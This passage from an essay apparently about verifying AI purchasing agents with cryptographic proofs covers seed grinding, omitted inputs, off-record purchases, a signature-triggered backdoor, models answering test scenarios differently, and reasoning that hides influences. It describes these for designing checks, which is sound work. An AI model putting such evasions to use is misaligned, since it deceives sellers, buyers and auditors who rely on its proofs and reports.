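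A commitment alone guarantees only that the policy stays the same, so the committed policy may be unfair. If it contains the line "decline every offer from this seller", the agent can do that and still honestly prove that it followed its policy. To let others check for unfair rules, the agent can publish the policy, show it to an auditor or prove that the policy has certain properties.

The agent can also choose which inputs to give the policy. A buyer's agent that promises to take the cheapest offer could receive offers of 58 and 62, enter only the 62 and prove that it was the lowest price on its list. Signed offers don't prevent this, because the agent can leave out an offer without altering any. To let sellers detect an omission, the agent could publish a commitment to the full list before deciding, and each seller could check that its own offer is included, as customers of an exchange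 check their balances. As with exchanges, this works only if the sellers check.

Grigor and colleagues acknowledge a related weakness in their system, which lets the operator withhold results, show only the ones it likes or reuse old proofs. If the seller included a fresh random number in every request, the operator could no longer reuse old proofs, but it could still withhold new ones.

An agent may also act where nobody asks for a proof. It could decline 72 in the official negotiation and then buy at 75 through another account. *Proof of Execution* (2026) proposes to give the passwords and keys for every action only to a program that records what it does. The agent can plan freely, but it can pay or place an order only through this program. The record is complete only if the deployment leaves no password or key outside the program, and cryptography can't detect one that was missed. The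 scheme also doesn't stop an agent from leaking the buyer's limit in an ordinary message.

A valid proof also does not show that the model does as much computation as its declared size suggests. Xia and colleagues warn in their November 2026 survey that a provider can choose weights that make a large model compute no more than a much smaller one.

### Who picks the seed?

Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same offer can lead to different decisions. If the agent picks the seed, it can try seeds in private until it gets the decision it wants. A decision with a probability of 0.1 turns up at least once in 22 tries with a probability of

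1 − 0.9²² ≈ 0.90.

The agent then produces a valid proof of the run with the lucky seed. Similarly, the operator of Grigor and colleagues' trading agent could ask the model 22 times and submit only its preferred reply.

The buyer's agent and the seller should therefore draw the seed jointly, as in Blum's coin toss, with the agent making the commitment. The agent also has to commit to its complete input before the draw. Otherwise it could keep the same seed and try 22 wordings of its private notes.

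The agent still learns the result first and may refuse to continue if the result doesn't suit it. Solberg discusses this problem for a server that generates text for a client. The client's random number determines the seed, but the server can decline to answer until it gets a number it prefers. Solberg suggests that clients count refusals, or send their number only after the server has committed to answering. A policy that makes no random choices avoids the problem.

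The same danger arises when a verifier checks only part of a computation. In *Seal, Then Sample* (2026), the prover commits to a whole run of a model and then proves a random sample of its parts. If the prover's commitments determined the sample, a cheating prover could adjust them until the sample missed the false part. With the settings for a 70-billion-parameter model and one false part, this would take only 1.019 attempts on average. The system therefore uses a random challenge from an outside source to choose the sample.

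That figure also implies that an honest draw would catch a single false part only about 2% of the time. Like the spot checks described earlier, this kind of sampling therefore gives little protection for one important purchase.

### Proving how a policy treats every input

A proof of one refusal tells the seller nothing certain about the next offer. For that, the agent would have to prove a different statement:

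There are weights W and a random string r such that C = Com(W; r), and for every input x the decision M(W, x) has property P.

P might be "the agent never pays more than 70" or "the seller's name doesn't affect the decision". Requiring P to hold for every input makes the proof much harder. General zero-knowledge proofs cover statements with a witness that a computer can check quickly, and even someone who knows W may have no quick way to check every input.

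For a short rule, the agent can try every possible input. A rule that depends on one of 101 prices, a delivery time from 0 to 90 days and whether the supplier is approved has 101 × 91 × 2 = 18,382 possible inputs. A language model has too many possible inputs for this. Qwen2.5-32B has a vocabulary of about 152,000 tokens, which allows more than 10⁵¹⁸ different prompts of 100 tokens.

A logical argument can cover all cases at once. If the public form of the rule is "accept only if the price is at most the secret limit", a single range proof that the limit is at most 70 shows that the agent never pays more than 70. Sellers can use the same idea to prove that their secret auction rules are truthful. For more complicated rules, the owner can look for a formal proof of the property and then show in zero knowledge that it has a valid one. Ning Luo and colleagues demonstrated such a method in 2022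 for proving that a secret logical formula has no solution. If the formula describes a violation of the policy, the lack of a solution means that no violation is possible.

Finding such a proof can be very hard. Rice's theorem of 1953 implies that no algorithm can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour has a given non-trivial property. A neural network of fixed size avoids this limit because it has a finite number of possible inputs, but checking them all may take too long. In 2017, Guy Katz and colleagues proved that it is NP-complete to decide whether any input makes a common type of network violate a simple condition. Their tool, Reluplex, could still verify properties of aircraft collision-avoidance networks with 300 units each. The hardness result concerns the worst case, so designers can choose small networks that are easy to verify. Later tools can verify larger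 networks, but they cannot check how a large language model responds to every possible prompt.

Testing can't fill this gap completely. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser, Michael Kim and colleagues showed how to use digital signatures to hide a trigger in a model. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, someone who can only query the model can't feasibly find an input that reveals the trigger. A purchasing agent with such a backdoor could accept any price from a seller who adds a secret signature to the order reference, and behave normally with everyone else.

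### Tested accuracy and fairness

A more limited proof covers only a sample of inputs, which someone else picks after the agent has committed to its policy. The accuracy proofs of models for sale and the audits in *zkLLMPoT* work this way.

The same approach can test fairness. Suppose an auditor takes 300 typical offers, copies each one with a different seller's name, and asks the agent to prove its decisions on both versions. If the policy makes random choices, both versions of an offer get the same seed. If the name changed the decision in 1% of such offers, all 300 pairs would match only about 5% of the time. A match in all 300 pairs is therefore good evidence that the name rarely matters for ordinary offers. It doesn't rule out a backdoor, and it is little evidence about offers unlike those in the test.

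*FairProof*, which Chhavi Yadav and colleagues presented in 2024, lets the provider of a small neural network prove more than how it behaves on sampled inputs. With each decision, the provider can prove that no sufficiently similar person would have received a different decision because of a protected attribute such as race or sex. The proof covers every input near the person's own data, but not the whole policy.

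### What would it take to prove intent?

If the buyer's agent passes over a cheap offer from seller A, A may want to know whether the agent meant to harm it. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) defines intention formally. Roughly, an agent intends to affect an outcome through an action if some other action would have been at least as good for the agent had it been guaranteed to produce the same outcome.

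Suppose seller A asks for 62 and delivers slowly, while seller B asks for 65 and delivers fast. A will go out of business if it loses the order. The agent buys from B. It might value either fast delivery or A's failure at 10. In both cases, buying from B is worth −65 + 10 = −55 and buying from A is worth −62.

| Situation | Agent that wants fast delivery | Agent that wants A to fail |
|---|---|---|
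| As it happened | Buys from B (−55 against −62) | Buys from B (−55 against −62) |
| Delivery is fast whichever seller it picks | Buys from A (−52 against −55) | Buys from B (−55 against −62) |
| A fails whichever seller it picks | Buys from B (−55 against −62) | Buys from A (−52 against −55) |

The agent that wants fast delivery would have bought from A if delivery had been fast either way. By Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's definition, it intended the fast delivery, and A's failure was a side effect it may have foreseen. The other agent intended A's failure, with fast delivery as the side effect. A proof of what happened covers only the first row of the table, where the two agents behave identically.

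Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues give a related definition for machine-learning systems in *The Reasons that Agents Act* (2024) and use it to infer the intentions of trained agents and language models from their behaviour. A seller could gather similar evidence with proofs by asking the agent to run its committed policy on the other two situations in the table and prove the results. Because the weights are the same, the agent can't substitute a friendlier policy for the test.

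These extra runs would still not establish the model's intent. A language model may recognise a hypothetical situation and answer differently than it would in a real purchase. Even if the prompt states that delivery will be fast either way, the model's choice may not reflect that. Many different aims also fit any short list of choices, and the weights contain no readable statement of the model's aim.

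### Stated reasons

The agent's model may write "I chose B because it delivers faster" before it gives its decision. The agent can prove that its model produced this sentence, but the proof doesn't show that delivery time influenced the decision.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested how often a model's written reasoning leaves out something that influenced its answer. They added hints to multiple-choice questions. When a model switched to the answer the hint suggested, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in its reasoning 25% of the time on average, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Newer models may do better, but a proof of inference would have been equally valid whether or not the reasoning mentioned the hint.

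Comparing runs with and without the hint showed its influence, and an agent could produce a proof of each run. The seller could likewise ask what the policy would have decided if B had delivered as slowly as A. If it would still have chosen B, delivery time can't have been the whole reason. Such a test can refute a stated reason more easily than confirm one, because a decision that changes may also have had other causes.

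### When reliable conduct is enough

A seller can reasonably reply that it wants the agreed price on the agreed date and doesn't care about the agent's motives, so an agent that pays for fear of losing a deposit is as good a customer as one that values honesty. Businesses already deal with each other on this basis, and they can't inspect people's motives either.

A committed policy gives the same decision for the same input and seed, whether in a test or a real purchase. This is one assurance a human buyer can't give, since a person can behave well during a trial period and change their mind afterwards. If the seller asks for proofs at times the agent can't predict, each one adds evidence about how the policy treats offers of that kind. For routine purchases with clear terms, this is a good reason to ask for proofs of conduct and leave intent aside.

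Intent matters more when the contract leaves the agent discretion. Suppose a flood destroys half of the buyer's stock, and the contract doesn't specify which suppliers the buyer must pay first. No earlier run covers this case, so the suppliers have to guess what the agent will do from what they think it is trying to achieve. Courts may also treat a buyer that deliberately drove a supplier out of business differently from one that simply preferred faster delivery, even if both placed the same orders.
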